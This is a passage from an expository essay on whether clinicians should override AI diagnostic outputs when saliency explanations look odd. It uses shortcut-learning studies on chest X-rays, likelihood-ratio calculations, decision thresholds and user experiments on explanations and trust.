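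Caruana and colleagues' model contains a more ordinary example. It treats a breathing rate of zero as a sign of low risk. In this dataset, a zero meant that the rate was missing, not that the patient had stopped breathing. Similarly, a zero for a blood test called BUN meant that nobody had measured the level or that staff had assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. A user who rejected a low-risk prediction because no living person has a BUN of zero would be rejecting a sensible inference. That inference could fail if the hospital began testing everyone, because a missing result might then only mean that someone had lost the sample.

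Sometimes a system responds to something that people can't see. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On X-rays the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and performance held up on data from other hospitals. Human experts can't do this, and the researchers couldn't identify the features responsible. So if a heatmap highlights a patch of lung that looks normal to a physician, the patch may still contain information she can't see. That information isn't necessarily a sign of disease, since a diagnostic system could be using race as a shortcut without anyone noticing.

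It can be hard to tell whether an unfamiliar reason is sound or a sign of error. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* reports that a radiologist had originally marked 38 films from patients with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 as normal, and that a model correctly flagged 17 of them. Most of the radiologists in the study couldn't see signs of the disease on these films either. The model may have found early signs that people miss, but a network that relied on the style of a text marker could also flag films on which radiologists see nothing, so the 17 correct flags don't show which explanation is right. Repeating the test at a hospital with different equipment and markers would be more informative.

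Ilyas and colleagues (2019) showed that patterns with no meaning for people can still be useful for prediction. They altered photographs so slightly that people would hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier mistake, say, a dog for a cat. They then labelled each altered picture with the classifier's wrong answer and trained a new classifier on these pictures. Nearly all of the labels would have looked wrong to a person, yet the new classifier was much better than chance at recognising unaltered photographs. The alterations must have contained patterns that really do go with cats. Such patterns are also fragile, since a change too small for people to see can add or remove them.

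### Why looking reasonable is a poor test

Researchers use "plausibility" to mean how convincing people find an explanation. They often measure it by how much the area a heatmap highlights overlaps with the area a human expert marked. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that introduced explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, the most common criterion.

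The paper argues that this is a mistake. Human answers are a sensible standard for a system's predictions, which are usually meant to match an expert's conclusions, but a bad standard for its explanations, because people and machines reach their conclusions in different ways. If a system relied on the marker, a good heatmap should highlight it, even though a radiologist would have circled the lung.

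Choosing explanation methods for their plausibility can also remove useful warnings. Suppose a system gives 100 wrong answers, 40 of them with odd heatmaps. Its developer switches to a method whose maps look better to radiologists, and only 10 of the wrong answers then have odd heatmaps. The system makes as many mistakes as before, but users have 30 fewer chances to notice one. The paper calls a plausible explanation of a wrong answer "misleading", and observes that the usual way of developing these methods does not tie plausible explanations to correct answers. It recommends using plausibility only as a step towards another goal, such as making plausibility track the quality of the system's decisions.

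Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether there is such a link. They trained two networks on films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and evaluated them on 25,554 films from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They scored each heatmap by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

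E = (share of the highlighting inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers).

If the chest region covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the highlighting, E is 1.5. If the highlighting is spread evenly over the whole image, E is 1.

They then measured how often a correct positive finding had a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For comparison, they did the same with the network's confidence, meaning how far its output was from the cut-off for a positive finding. These are the results for the first network, with heatmaps from Grad-CAM:

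| Hospital | Heatmap score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

In Hanoi, a heatmap centred on the chest was a modest sign that the finding was correct, but at the NIH and Stanford it was no sign at all. After adjusting for confidence, NIH findings with better-looking heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so a rule fitted to the NIH data made error detection worse in Hanoi. For the second network, the heatmap score was close to useless at every site (0.522 to 0.536).

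This is good evidence that a heatmap on the lungs shouldn't reassure the physician much, but weaker evidence about a bright corner. Fewer than 3% of the first network's positive findings had a score below 1, so the study included few maps as odd as hers. The systems were also much less accurate than the one she uses, with only 34% to 53% of their positive findings correct. A more accurate system might show a different pattern, but that would need testing at her hospital.

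### What a shortcut means for a single output

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but not in other settings. An output that depends on one is probably right where the shortcut still works. Elsewhere it has no support, though it may be right by chance. In a 2021 article from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, DeGrave describes a system that judges a patient to be elderly and infers that COVID-19 is more likely. He says this shortcut "is not wrong per se", because the disease is more common in older patients, but a physician wouldn't expect an X-ray finding to rest on it.

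Robbins has a similar example from chess. A player might choose a move because it makes the board look balanced, and the move might happen to be the best one available. The player's reason doesn't justify rejecting the move, but it does mean that nobody should take the player's advice on the next one.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the closest study to the physician's case. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the films from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. A network could identify each film's hospital more than 99.9% of the time, partly from features such as text markers. Ranking every Mount Sinai film as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH film, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

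A model trained on films from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on films from Indiana. Zech and colleagues then chose the training films so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, and the resulting model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test films. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital, the model scored higher on films from the two hospitals, but not on films from Indiana.

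Even at the hospitals where the shortcut worked, the model's AUC of 0.931 was misleading for individual patients. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone. Much of its apparent skill came from telling the hospitals apart, which doesn't help a doctor compare two patients in the same hospital.

About 10% of the films from the two hospitals combined showed pneumonia. If a marker shows that a film came from Mount Sinai, the probability rises to 34%. That helps someone who didn't know where the film was taken, but a Mount Sinai physician already knew. If the report depended only on the marker, her patient would be no more likely to have pneumonia than anyone else X-rayed there. At the Indiana hospitals, a similar marker could produce the same report for a patient whose risk was only 1.0%, the share of films there that showed pneumonia.

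So the user has to ask whether her case resembles the tested ones in whatever way makes the shortcut work. She still has to ask this when the system has done well at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body at new hospitals as well as the original ones, so a system could use such features as shortcuts and still do well in an outside test.

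That may be tolerable if the user cares only about average accuracy, but the errors will fall on the patients who don't fit the pattern. A system that infers COVID-19 from age will tend to miss young patients who have it and flag old patients who don't.

### Questions to ask about an odd reason

A few questions can help the physician decide whether reliance on the marker is a sign of error.

1. Can anyone explain why the feature would go with the answer? Intensive care explains the asthma pattern, and doctors' habits explain why a missing blood test goes with low risk. For the marker, the physician could ask the technicians. They may tell her that the emergency department has its own style of marker, and that patients who arrive there with a cough are often very ill. If every department uses the same markers, the system may have learned a coincidence in its training data.

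2. Does that explanation apply to this patient? If her film came from the emergency department, the marker may mean what it meant in the test data. If a technician on another ward borrowed the marker for a routine check before surgery, it doesn't.

3. Does the feature reveal anything the user doesn't already know? The physician knows which department her patient came from and how ill he looks. A marker that only reveals the department gives her no further reason to believe the report. A faint pattern in the lung might.

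4. Would acting on the output change what made it accurate? This is the question that exposes the asthma problem, because sending asthmatic patients home would take away the care that kept them alive. The marker doesn't raise the same problem, since giving this patient antibiotics won't change how often pneumonia occurs among emergency patients.

5. Does the feature still predict the answer when other things are equal? An auditor could compare marked and unmarked films from the same department, using CT scans to find out who had pneumonia. If pneumonia is equally common in both groups, the marker itself is not a useful sign within that department.

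The last question is the most reliable guide, but nobody can answer it from one X-ray. Janizek similarly says in the Allen School article that a system may appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that problems only become clear over many. Auditors can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a system on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", models that test whether a single property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates patients with COVID-19 from patients without it. These models detected both shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection that computer scientists had assembled, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

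If the technicians can't explain the marker and nobody has compared the films, the physician should treat the report as unsupported and examine the patient's lungs by other means. She should be slower to dismiss a bright patch over normal-looking lung, because disease can affect the lung in ways she can't see on the film.

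## Combining the explanation with the track record

The physician now has a faithful heatmap that counts against the report, no good reason why a text marker would go with pneumonia, and a system that is right 95% of the time. The physician can weigh the heatmap against the record with a short calculation, if someone has counted how often odd heatmaps accompany right and wrong outputs.

### The odds rule

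Suppose the system labelled each of 1,000 past films as pneumonia or no pneumonia and, for simplicity, was right 95% of the time whichever answer it gave. Reviewers who didn't know which outputs were right judged each heatmap odd or ordinary. They called it odd for 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones.

| | Output right | Output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd heatmap | 95 | 30 | 125 |
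| Ordinary heatmap | 855 | 20 | 875 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The physician's film belongs in the top row, where the system was right on 95 films out of 125, or 76%. The odd heatmap raises the risk of error from 5% to 24%, but the report is still probably right.

The same calculation is easier to reuse with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. If D is the odd heatmap, then

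p(wrong | D) / p(right | D) = [ p(wrong) / p(right) ] × [ p(D | wrong) / p(D | right) ].

This follows from writing Bayes' theorem once for "wrong" and once for "right" and dividing the first by the second. The first factor on the right-hand side comes from the track record and is 5/95, or 1/19. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as often the sign appears when the output is wrong as when it is right, and is 60/10 = 6. The odds that the report is wrong are therefore 6/19, a probability of 6/25, or 24%.

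When there are only two possible answers, overriding a correct output always creates an error. A physician who overrode all 125 flagged outputs would correct 30 errors but create 95 new ones. Her accuracy would be 88.5%, compared with 95% if she had never seen the heatmaps and had accepted every output.

The result changes if odd heatmaps accompany only 2% of right outputs, or 19 films. The ratio is then 30, a flagged output is 61% likely to be wrong, and overriding all 49 flagged outputs raises accuracy to 96.1%.

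If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the break-even ratio is the system's accuracy divided by its error rate, because that ratio makes the odds even. It is 4 for a system that is right 80% of the time, 19 at 95%, and 99 at 99%. People who want to rely on the record are therefore right that a better record should make overrides rarer, but some explanations can still matter unless the record is perfect.

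### How large the ratio can be

A ratio of 19 is hard to reach. Even if every wrong output had an odd heatmap, the ratio couldn't exceed 1 divided by the share of correct outputs that have one. So overriding a 95% accurate system because of an odd heatmap can be worthwhile only if fewer than about 5% of its correct outputs have odd heatmaps.

The PulmoX-Net classifier was 89% accurate, so its break-even ratio was about 8. Artifacts drove 9 of the 100 heatmaps that clinicians reviewed from its correct outputs. Overriding the classifier when an artifact drove its heatmap would therefore have helped only if artifacts drove more than 73% of the heatmaps from its wrong outputs, but nobody measured that share.

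The figures in Chapagai and colleagues' paper give rough estimates of some real ratios. In Hanoi, 56.6% of their first network's positive findings were wrong, compared with 50.3% in the half whose heatmaps concentrated most on the chest. Heatmaps from the other, worse-looking half were therefore about 1.3 times as common among wrong findings as among right ones. At the NIH the ratio was about 0.95, so a worse-looking heatmap was very slightly reassuring. In Hanoi, the ratio for the less confident half of findings was about 1.9, so low confidence was a better warning of error than a worse-looking heatmap.

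A very strange heatmap might be more informative than one from a category that includes half of all heatmaps. But *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heatmaps, describes three studies in which the maps looked almost identical for right and wrong predictions, so maps like these have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, found a much stronger pattern in lung CT scans. They trained three networks to detect cancer, with accuracies from 94% to 99%, and in every wrong output LIME mostly highlighted areas outside the lungs. Their accuracy figures match 2, 3 and 9 errors in 144 images, so the pattern probably rests on about 14 errors. They also don't report how many right outputs had LIME highlights mostly outside the lungs. The best network had a break-even ratio of 71, so even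 a sign that appeared on both of its errors would justify overriding it only if the sign also appeared on fewer than two of its 142 right outputs.

Flawed written reasoning also seems to be a weak sign of a wrong answer, at least for the models researchers have studied. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) examined 10,734 pieces of step-by-step reasoning from three small language models. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of the right answers came with flawed reasoning. Even if every wrong answer did too, flawed reasoning would be only 1.4 to 2 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a similar result for 146 competition mathematics problems. The models answered 117 correctly, but human reviewers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those answers, which again limits the ratio to about 2. Stronger models may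 reason more soundly, so this count needs repeating for the model in use.

The ratio also depends on what counts as a bad explanation. Advani had other language models score each step from 0 to 1 and called the reasoning flawed if the average was below 0.8. Requiring stronger evidence of a flaw would flag fewer right answers. In the X-ray case, the hospital could flag only films where the covering test confirms that the marker drove the output. If that flagged 10 wrong outputs and 5 right ones, the ratio would be 38, and overriding them would raise accuracy to 95.5% instead of lowering it. The hospital would still miss 40 of the 50 errors.

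### Checking instead of overriding

An explanation that is too weak to justify an override can still show which cases to check. In the earlier example with a ratio of 6, 125 films were flagged for odd heatmaps. If a second test is right on 98% of these films and the physician uses its answer for them, she will be right on about 122.5 flagged films and 855 unflagged ones. Her accuracy will be about 97.8%, compared with 95% for the system alone and 88.5% for overriding it on every flagged film.

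She gains 27.5 right answers from 125 tests, or one for every 4.5 tests. If she had picked 125 films at random, she would have gained fewer than four. If she also tested the 875 films with ordinary heatmaps, and the test was equally accurate on those, she would gain only another 2.5, because the system is already right on nearly 98% of them.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives a general method for choices like this. It derives two threshold probabilities of disease, one between withholding treatment and testing further, and one between testing further and treating immediately. The same method works for accepting, checking and overriding an output. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, and let a wrong decision carry a loss of 1 unit. The expected loss is then p for accepting and 1 − p for overriding. If the test itself adds a loss of k units and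 is wrong 2% of the time, the expected loss for checking is k + 0.02.

With k = 0.1, the physician should accept the output if p is below 12%, override it if p is above 88%, and check in between. She should therefore check at both 24% and 61%, although at 61% overriding would be better than accepting. For a system with 95% accuracy, a ratio of about 2.6 is enough to justify a check, but when a check is available, overriding without checking requires a ratio of about 139. If k were 0.3, the lower threshold would rise to 32%, and she should accept the report at 24%.

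The 98% figure has to hold for the flagged films, which may be harder than average. It is also unlikely to hold for a colleague who reads the system's report before looking at the same film, since he may repeat the system's mistake.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one rarely cost the same. If these costs are C_accept and C_reject, overriding beats accepting when

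p(wrong | D) / p(right | D) > C_reject / C_accept.

When an output is 76% likely to be right, overriding it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output does more than 76/24, or about 3.2, times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If C_accept and C_reject are the harms of these two errors, the break-even ratio for the heatmap becomes 19 × C_reject / C_accept.

The same heatmap can justify overriding one answer and not the other. Suppose that leaving pneumonia untreated is ten times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics. If the system reports pneumonia, rejecting a correct output is the worse mistake, and the break-even ratio rises to 190. If the system reports no pneumonia, accepting a wrong output is the worse mistake, and the ratio falls to 1.9. A heatmap with a ratio of 6 is then strong enough to justify treating a patient the system has cleared, but far too weak to justify withholding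 treatment from one it has flagged. In both cases, checking further might still be better than accepting or overriding the output.

### Starting from a different record

The starting odds should come from the most informative reference class with enough cases. If the physician's patient belongs to a subgroup in which the system is right only 60% of the time, the odds of error start at 40/60. An odd heatmap with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises them to 4, so the output is 80% likely to be wrong. In 50 such cases, odd heatmaps would flag 12 of the 20 errors and 3 of the 30 right answers. Overriding the 15 flagged outputs would raise accuracy from 60% to 78%.

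The type of answer can matter just as much. In the hospital where 10% of patients have pneumonia, 45 of the system's 140 pneumonia reports were wrong, despite its overall accuracy of 95%. An odd heatmap with a ratio of 6 makes such a report 74% likely to be wrong. Only 5 of the system's 860 reports of no pneumonia were wrong, so the same ratio raises their risk of error to 3.4%.

These calculations assume that the ratio is the same in every group, which someone has to check. In the 60% subgroup, for example, half of the correct outputs might have odd heatmaps. The ratio would then be 1.2, and a flagged output would be only 44% likely to be wrong.

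The physician can be justified in overriding the report here even though the heatmap only undercuts it and doesn't show that the lungs are clear. If the heatmap cancels the report completely, the patient's risk returns to this hospital's 10% rate, so "no pneumonia" is the better answer. If half of the hospital's patients had pneumonia, the risk would return to 50%, and the physician would have no reason to favor either answer.

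### More than two possible answers

If a system chooses among many diagnoses, a user who rejects its answer still has to find the right one. Let q be the chance that her replacement is right when the system is wrong. If all wrong diagnoses are equally bad, overriding is better only when the odds of error, given the explanation, multiplied by q exceed 1. For a 95% accurate system, the explanation must therefore be more than 19/q times as likely to appear when the system is wrong as when it is right.

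A user who finds the right alternative half the time therefore needs a ratio of 38. With the earlier ratio of 30, she would correct 15 of the 30 flagged errors and change 19 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy would drop to 94.6%. Now suppose a flagged diagnosis is 61% likely to be wrong and four alternatives are equally likely. Each alternative has a probability of about 15%, compared with 39% for the system's answer. The system is probably wrong, but its answer is still the best single guess, so the user should usually look for more evidence.

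### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which nearly everyone would overrule a formula. Suppose a formula with a good record gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who hears this should drop the prediction, even if they have no record of predicting cinema visits.

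She can do so because the formula didn't take his leg into account, the fact is easy to establish, and hardly anyone with a newly broken leg goes to the cinema, whatever their other habits. If only one such person in 100 goes, the estimate becomes 1% instead of 90%. Averaging the two would give about 45%, far too high. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites a finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that people often blend their own judgement with an algorithm's recommendation. As a result, they rely on the algorithm too much when their own insights are more valuable and too little when those insights are less valuable.

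Most private facts are weaker evidence than a broken leg, and the odds rule can help to sort them. Suppose a pneumonia report is 95% likely to be right, but the patient had inhaled smoke. If 4% of patients with wrong reports had inhaled smoke, compared with 0.1% of patients with right ones, the ratio is 40 and the report is now 68% likely to be wrong. Suppose instead that the patient says he feels well. If 20% of patients with wrong reports say this, compared with 5% of those with right ones, the ratio is 4 and the report is 17% likely to be wrong, which could justify checking it but not overriding it.

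The fact must also be new to the system. If the system had a record of the patient's smoke exposure, the physician would need the ratio among patients for whom it had that information. Sometimes the system has the information indirectly. A model might infer asthma from a list of prescriptions even if its input never includes the word.

Users also have to avoid treating too many cases as broken-leg exceptions. Suppose a system is 95% accurate, and a physician overrides it in 100 of 1,000 cases because she thinks those patients are special. If the system was wrong in 20 of the 100, she has some insight, since that is four times its usual error rate. But she also overrode 80 correct answers, so accuracy falls to 89%.

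The marker in the X-ray case concerns how the system reached its report, not the patient, so it is not a "broken leg".

### Why an ideal reasoner wouldn't need the explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the system's inputs and its prediction. Let X be the information about the case, Ŷ the prediction and Z the explanation. Let R be the best average payoff that anyone could achieve with a given set of information. Then

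R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The explanation program calculates Z from the inputs and the prediction, so for a given film and report, it produces the same heatmap whether or not the patient has pneumonia. Once the reasoner has taken the film and report into account, the heatmap's likelihood ratio is therefore 1. Guo and colleagues call the explanation a "garbling" of the other information, meaning that someone could produce it from that information without knowing the truth. A theorem by David Blackwell implies that a garbling can never be worth more than the original information.

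The prediction is redundant for the same reason. The system calculated it from the film, so an ideal reasoner who has the whole film doesn't need the system either.

This is consistent with the ratio of 6, which measures how much the heatmap adds for someone who knows only the system's record. The ideal reasoner knows how often each possible combination of film and report goes with pneumonia, which no physician knows. The proof therefore allows explanations to help, but only when users don't extract everything from the information they already have, as is surely true of physicians reading X-rays.

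Guo and colleagues describe two ways in which explanations can help such people:

- A user may get only a blurred version of the information in the film. It may be easier for her to learn how heatmaps go with errors than to learn how millions of pixels go with disease.
- A user may have accurate beliefs but act on them unreliably, perhaps because she is short of time. An explanation can help her estimate the chance that the prediction is right, and she can then rely on it to that extent.

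They also describe a user whom an ordinary explanation can't help. She has no idea how the case information or the predictions relate to the truth, so she has no basis for judging either the prediction or the explanation. An explanation would help her only if it directly stated something like the probability that the prediction is right. A physician who has no idea whether errors are more common when heatmaps look odd has much the same problem with a heatmap.

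To measure how much an explanation could help, the researchers start with how much the case information can raise the best achievable payoff. In an example about whether to perform a biopsy, based on chest X-rays and hospital records, it raised that payoff by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what someone could achieve without it. LIME, SHAP and examples of similar or contrasting cases each supplied much less on their own. They also added little to physicians' decisions, which the researchers simulated from radiology reports. Most of the benefit would have to come from explanations that helped people get more information from the X-ray itself.

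The last step is to test real users. In data from an earlier experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, heatmaps of important words raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by about 7 points, and the two confidence intervals overlapped. Some of the benefit may therefore have depended little on what the heatmaps showed about the system.

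The proof still holds if the reasoner has information that the system lacks, such as the smoke or the broken leg, because the heatmap depends only on the film and the report. But the best payoff from the system's inputs alone may then be lower than what a physician could achieve. Guo and colleagues suggest testing for such knowledge by checking whether adding people's decisions to the model's inputs raises the best achievable payoff. If it does, people know something useful that the inputs leave out, and the higher payoff is the right benchmark.

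### Counting the same evidence twice

The odds rule gives the wrong answer if the starting odds already take the explanation into account. In the earlier example, the system was right on 873 of 900 ordinary films and 77 of 100 marked ones. If the heatmap highlights the marker on exactly those 100 films, the highlight appears with 23 of the 50 wrong outputs and 77 of the 950 right ones, so it is about 5.7 times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one. Starting from the overall record, the odds of error on a highlighted film are 1/19 × 5.7, or about 0.3, which is a probability of 23%.

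A physician might instead start with the record for marked films, where the risk of error is already 23%, and then multiply the odds of error by 5.7 because the heatmap looks odd. She would conclude that the report is 63% likely to be wrong and override it, even though it is 77% likely to be right. Her mistake is to count the same evidence twice, since on these films the heatmap adds no information beyond the presence of the marker.

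When there are two signs, the correct rule is

odds of error = starting odds × ratio for the first sign × ratio for the second sign among cases that have the first.

If the hospital has already counted errors among films with odd heatmaps, the physician can use that figure and skip the multiplication. She should also find out whether the track record covers the system's outputs or the hospital's final decisions, because the final decisions already reflect earlier overrides.

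A heatmap can also repeat information already in the system's confidence. Chapagai and colleagues point out that, for networks that average over the image in their last step, the score equals the average value of one common kind of heatmap plus a constant. A physician who discounts a report because its score was low, and again because the map was weak overall, has counted the same fact twice. Among positive findings, however, how strongly the map concentrated on the chest was nearly unrelated to confidence. Adding this measure to confidence still helped little, improving the AUC for detecting errors by at most 0.011.

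The physician's own opinion can overlap with the explanation too. If she thinks the left lung looks clear, she will also find it odd that the heatmap highlights it. Both doubts come from the same impression of the film, so if she is wrong about the lung, both are unfounded.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much overlap can matter. In its example, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a physician and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. After two independent flags, the chance is 83.1%. If the system had only repeated the physician's evidence, the chance would still be 6.5% after the second flag.

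They also work out when this mistake makes advice harmful. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In their model, someone who treats all of it as new still benefits if λ is below one half. Above one half, a weak AI makes her less accurate than she would be alone. It starts to help only when its precision exceeds

(τ₀ + τ_H) × (2λ − 1),

where τ₀ is the precision of what she knew at the start and τ_H is the precision of her own evidence. Precision here means 1 divided by the variance, so a more precise source makes smaller errors. If both precisions are 1 and λ is 0.6, the AI needs a precision above 0.4. The model concerns an AI's recommendations, but explanations should carry a similar risk, since the heatmap, the report and the physician's own reading all come from one film.

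Radiologists seem to make this mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and neglected the overlap between the predictions and their own information.

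## How well people use explanations to catch errors

Most users have no record of how often odd explanations accompany right and wrong outputs, so they have to rely on their own judgement when they see one. Experiments can score these judgements with the likelihood ratio that the odds rule uses. If people reject 40% of a system's wrong outputs and 20% of its right ones, the ratio is 2. For yes-or-no questions, the break-even ratio is 3 for a system that is right 75% of the time and 4 for one that is right 80% of the time.

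Few studies report both how often people reject wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones. Many report only how much people trusted a system or how often they agreed with it. Someone who rejects outputs at random can agree with the system as often as someone who catches its errors.

### Poor explanations with the same answers

Several experiments changed a system's explanations while keeping its answers the same. In one, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020, *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*) asked 160 crowd workers 20 yes-or-no questions each about cooking videos, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate. The system answered 16 of the 20 correctly. Its explanations marked the relevant parts of the video and listed the actions, objects and places it had detected. One group saw these explanations, a second saw explanations for other questions, a third saw only the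 answers, and a fourth worked without the system.

People who saw mismatched explanations agreed with the system less often than people who saw no explanations, and they made more errors. They even made more errors than the group without the system. They must have rejected more right answers, as a little algebra shows. Let a be the share of right answers that people accept and w the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

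agreement = 0.8a + 0.2w

accuracy = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − w).

The two add up to 1.6a + 0.2. Since both were lower with mismatched explanations, a must have been lower too.

Nourani and colleagues think these people lost trust in the system and were quick to dismiss its answers. They did work faster than the group without explanations. But the explanations also marked part of the video, and people may have watched only that part. Someone who did so and saw no orange would answer "no", whatever she thought of the system. The groups gave similar estimates of the system's accuracy at the end, which fits this second reading a little better.

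Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to label tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with a classifier's help. They had usable answers from 286 people. The classifiers were right on 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets. Some people saw four highlighted words in each tweet, which were either the words that most influenced the classifier or words chosen at random. The average trust scores on a questionnaire were:

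| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy mattered more than explanations. Random words reduced trust in the 76% accurate classifier, while for the most accurate one, even faithful explanations did.

When the 97% accurate classifier was wrong about a tweet that a person had first labelled correctly, people switched to the wrong label 36% of the time if they saw the influential words, 17% if they saw random words, and 6% if they saw no explanation. So the explanations that lowered people's reported trust still seemed to make them follow more errors. These rates are uncertain because the classifier was so accurate that each person had at most about one chance to make this mistake, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the results of this measure ambiguous.

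With the 76% accurate classifier, random words shown as explanations made people abandon more of the labels they had first agreed with. They abandoned 19% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, compared with 5% and 1% without explanations. The ratio of wrong to right labels abandoned, by these rates, was about 4 with random words and 5 without, but rounding alone could explain the difference. The figures also leave out people who disagreed from the start, so the ratios don't cover all rejections.

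A larger experiment found no clear loss of trust. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, had 1,058 people guess ages from photographs of faces, most of them with a model's prediction to help. Some also saw a heatmap, which came from the model itself, from another model that had learned to use the background, or from a program that placed bright patches at random around the edge of the picture. People were off by 10.0 years on average without the model and 8.4 years with its prediction alone. With the three kinds of heatmap, the average error was 8.0, 8.5 and 8.7 years, none of which differed significantly from the error with the prediction alone.

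Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's. Faulty heatmaps didn't significantly widen the gap between the guesses, even when the model's prediction was poor. People rated the random heatmaps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, not far below the 5.37 they gave the genuine ones. One participant noticed that the model had done a poor job of finding the face, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

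In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated chatbot. The chatbot got 13 puzzles right but gave irrelevant explanations for 6 of those. In one puzzle, the students had to find the odd one out in a list of words. The chatbot correctly chose "flowers" but said the other words were colours, when the real reason was that they were names of flowers.

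The students did significantly worse when a right answer had an irrelevant explanation than when it had a good one, and the drop was larger among weaker students. Their confidence was not significantly lower. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the students were satisfied with the explanations and didn't check the answers. This can't fully explain the result, because students who accepted these answers would have been right. Some must have rejected a right answer and been about as confident in their own wrong one. The study is small, and because it had no group without explanations, it can't show whether an irrelevant explanation is worse than none.

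### Why the results differ

The explanations mattered more when people needed them to do the task. The video explanations could save someone from watching a whole clip, so a wrong one could send them to the wrong part of it. But anyone can guess an age by looking at a face, and people who saw genuine heatmaps spent only about 6 seconds on each photograph, less than a second longer than people who saw just the prediction.

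Doubt is harder to detect when people guess an age than when they answer yes or no. A small doubt can lead someone to reject an answer in a yes-or-no task, but someone guessing an age can respond to it by moving just a year or two away from the prediction. Chu and colleagues' results are compatible with random heatmaps moving guesses up to 1.48 years further from the prediction, a sizeable effect compared with the usual distance between guess and prediction. Their experiment therefore shows that any loss of trust was limited, but it doesn't rule one out.

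Researchers also mean different things by trust. In an earlier study by Nourani and colleagues, meaningless explanations made people underestimate the accuracy of a fictitious image classifier. In the video study, people's estimates hardly changed but their answers did. Researchers relying only on a questionnaire would have missed that damage, and in the tweet experiment they would have overestimated how cautiously people acted.

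In the video, tweet and age experiments, the poor-explanation group saw a poor explanation with every answer, right or wrong. A poor explanation therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, and people would have done best to ignore it when judging whether an answer was wrong. These experiments can show that people overreact to poor explanations, but not how well people would use an explanation that did signal error.

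In the puzzle experiment, by contrast, all 6 of the chatbot's wrong answers had misleading explanations, as did 6 of its 13 right ones, so misleading explanations were 13/6, or about 2.2, times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. An answer with a misleading explanation had a 50% chance of being wrong, so a student who noticed the problem had reason to doubt the answer. But each puzzle had four possible answers, so rejecting one didn't tell her which was right. If she could find the right one half the time when the chatbot was wrong, rejecting all 12 answers with misleading explanations would have given her 3 correct answers, compared with 6 for accepting them all. Her best response was to work through the puzzle before deciding.

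### How people use the track record

To weigh an odd explanation properly, people also have to give the system's track record the right weight. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied how laypeople's trust in a system responds to its stated accuracy, which researchers tell them in advance, and its observed accuracy, which they see for themselves. Both affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could depend on what people then observed.

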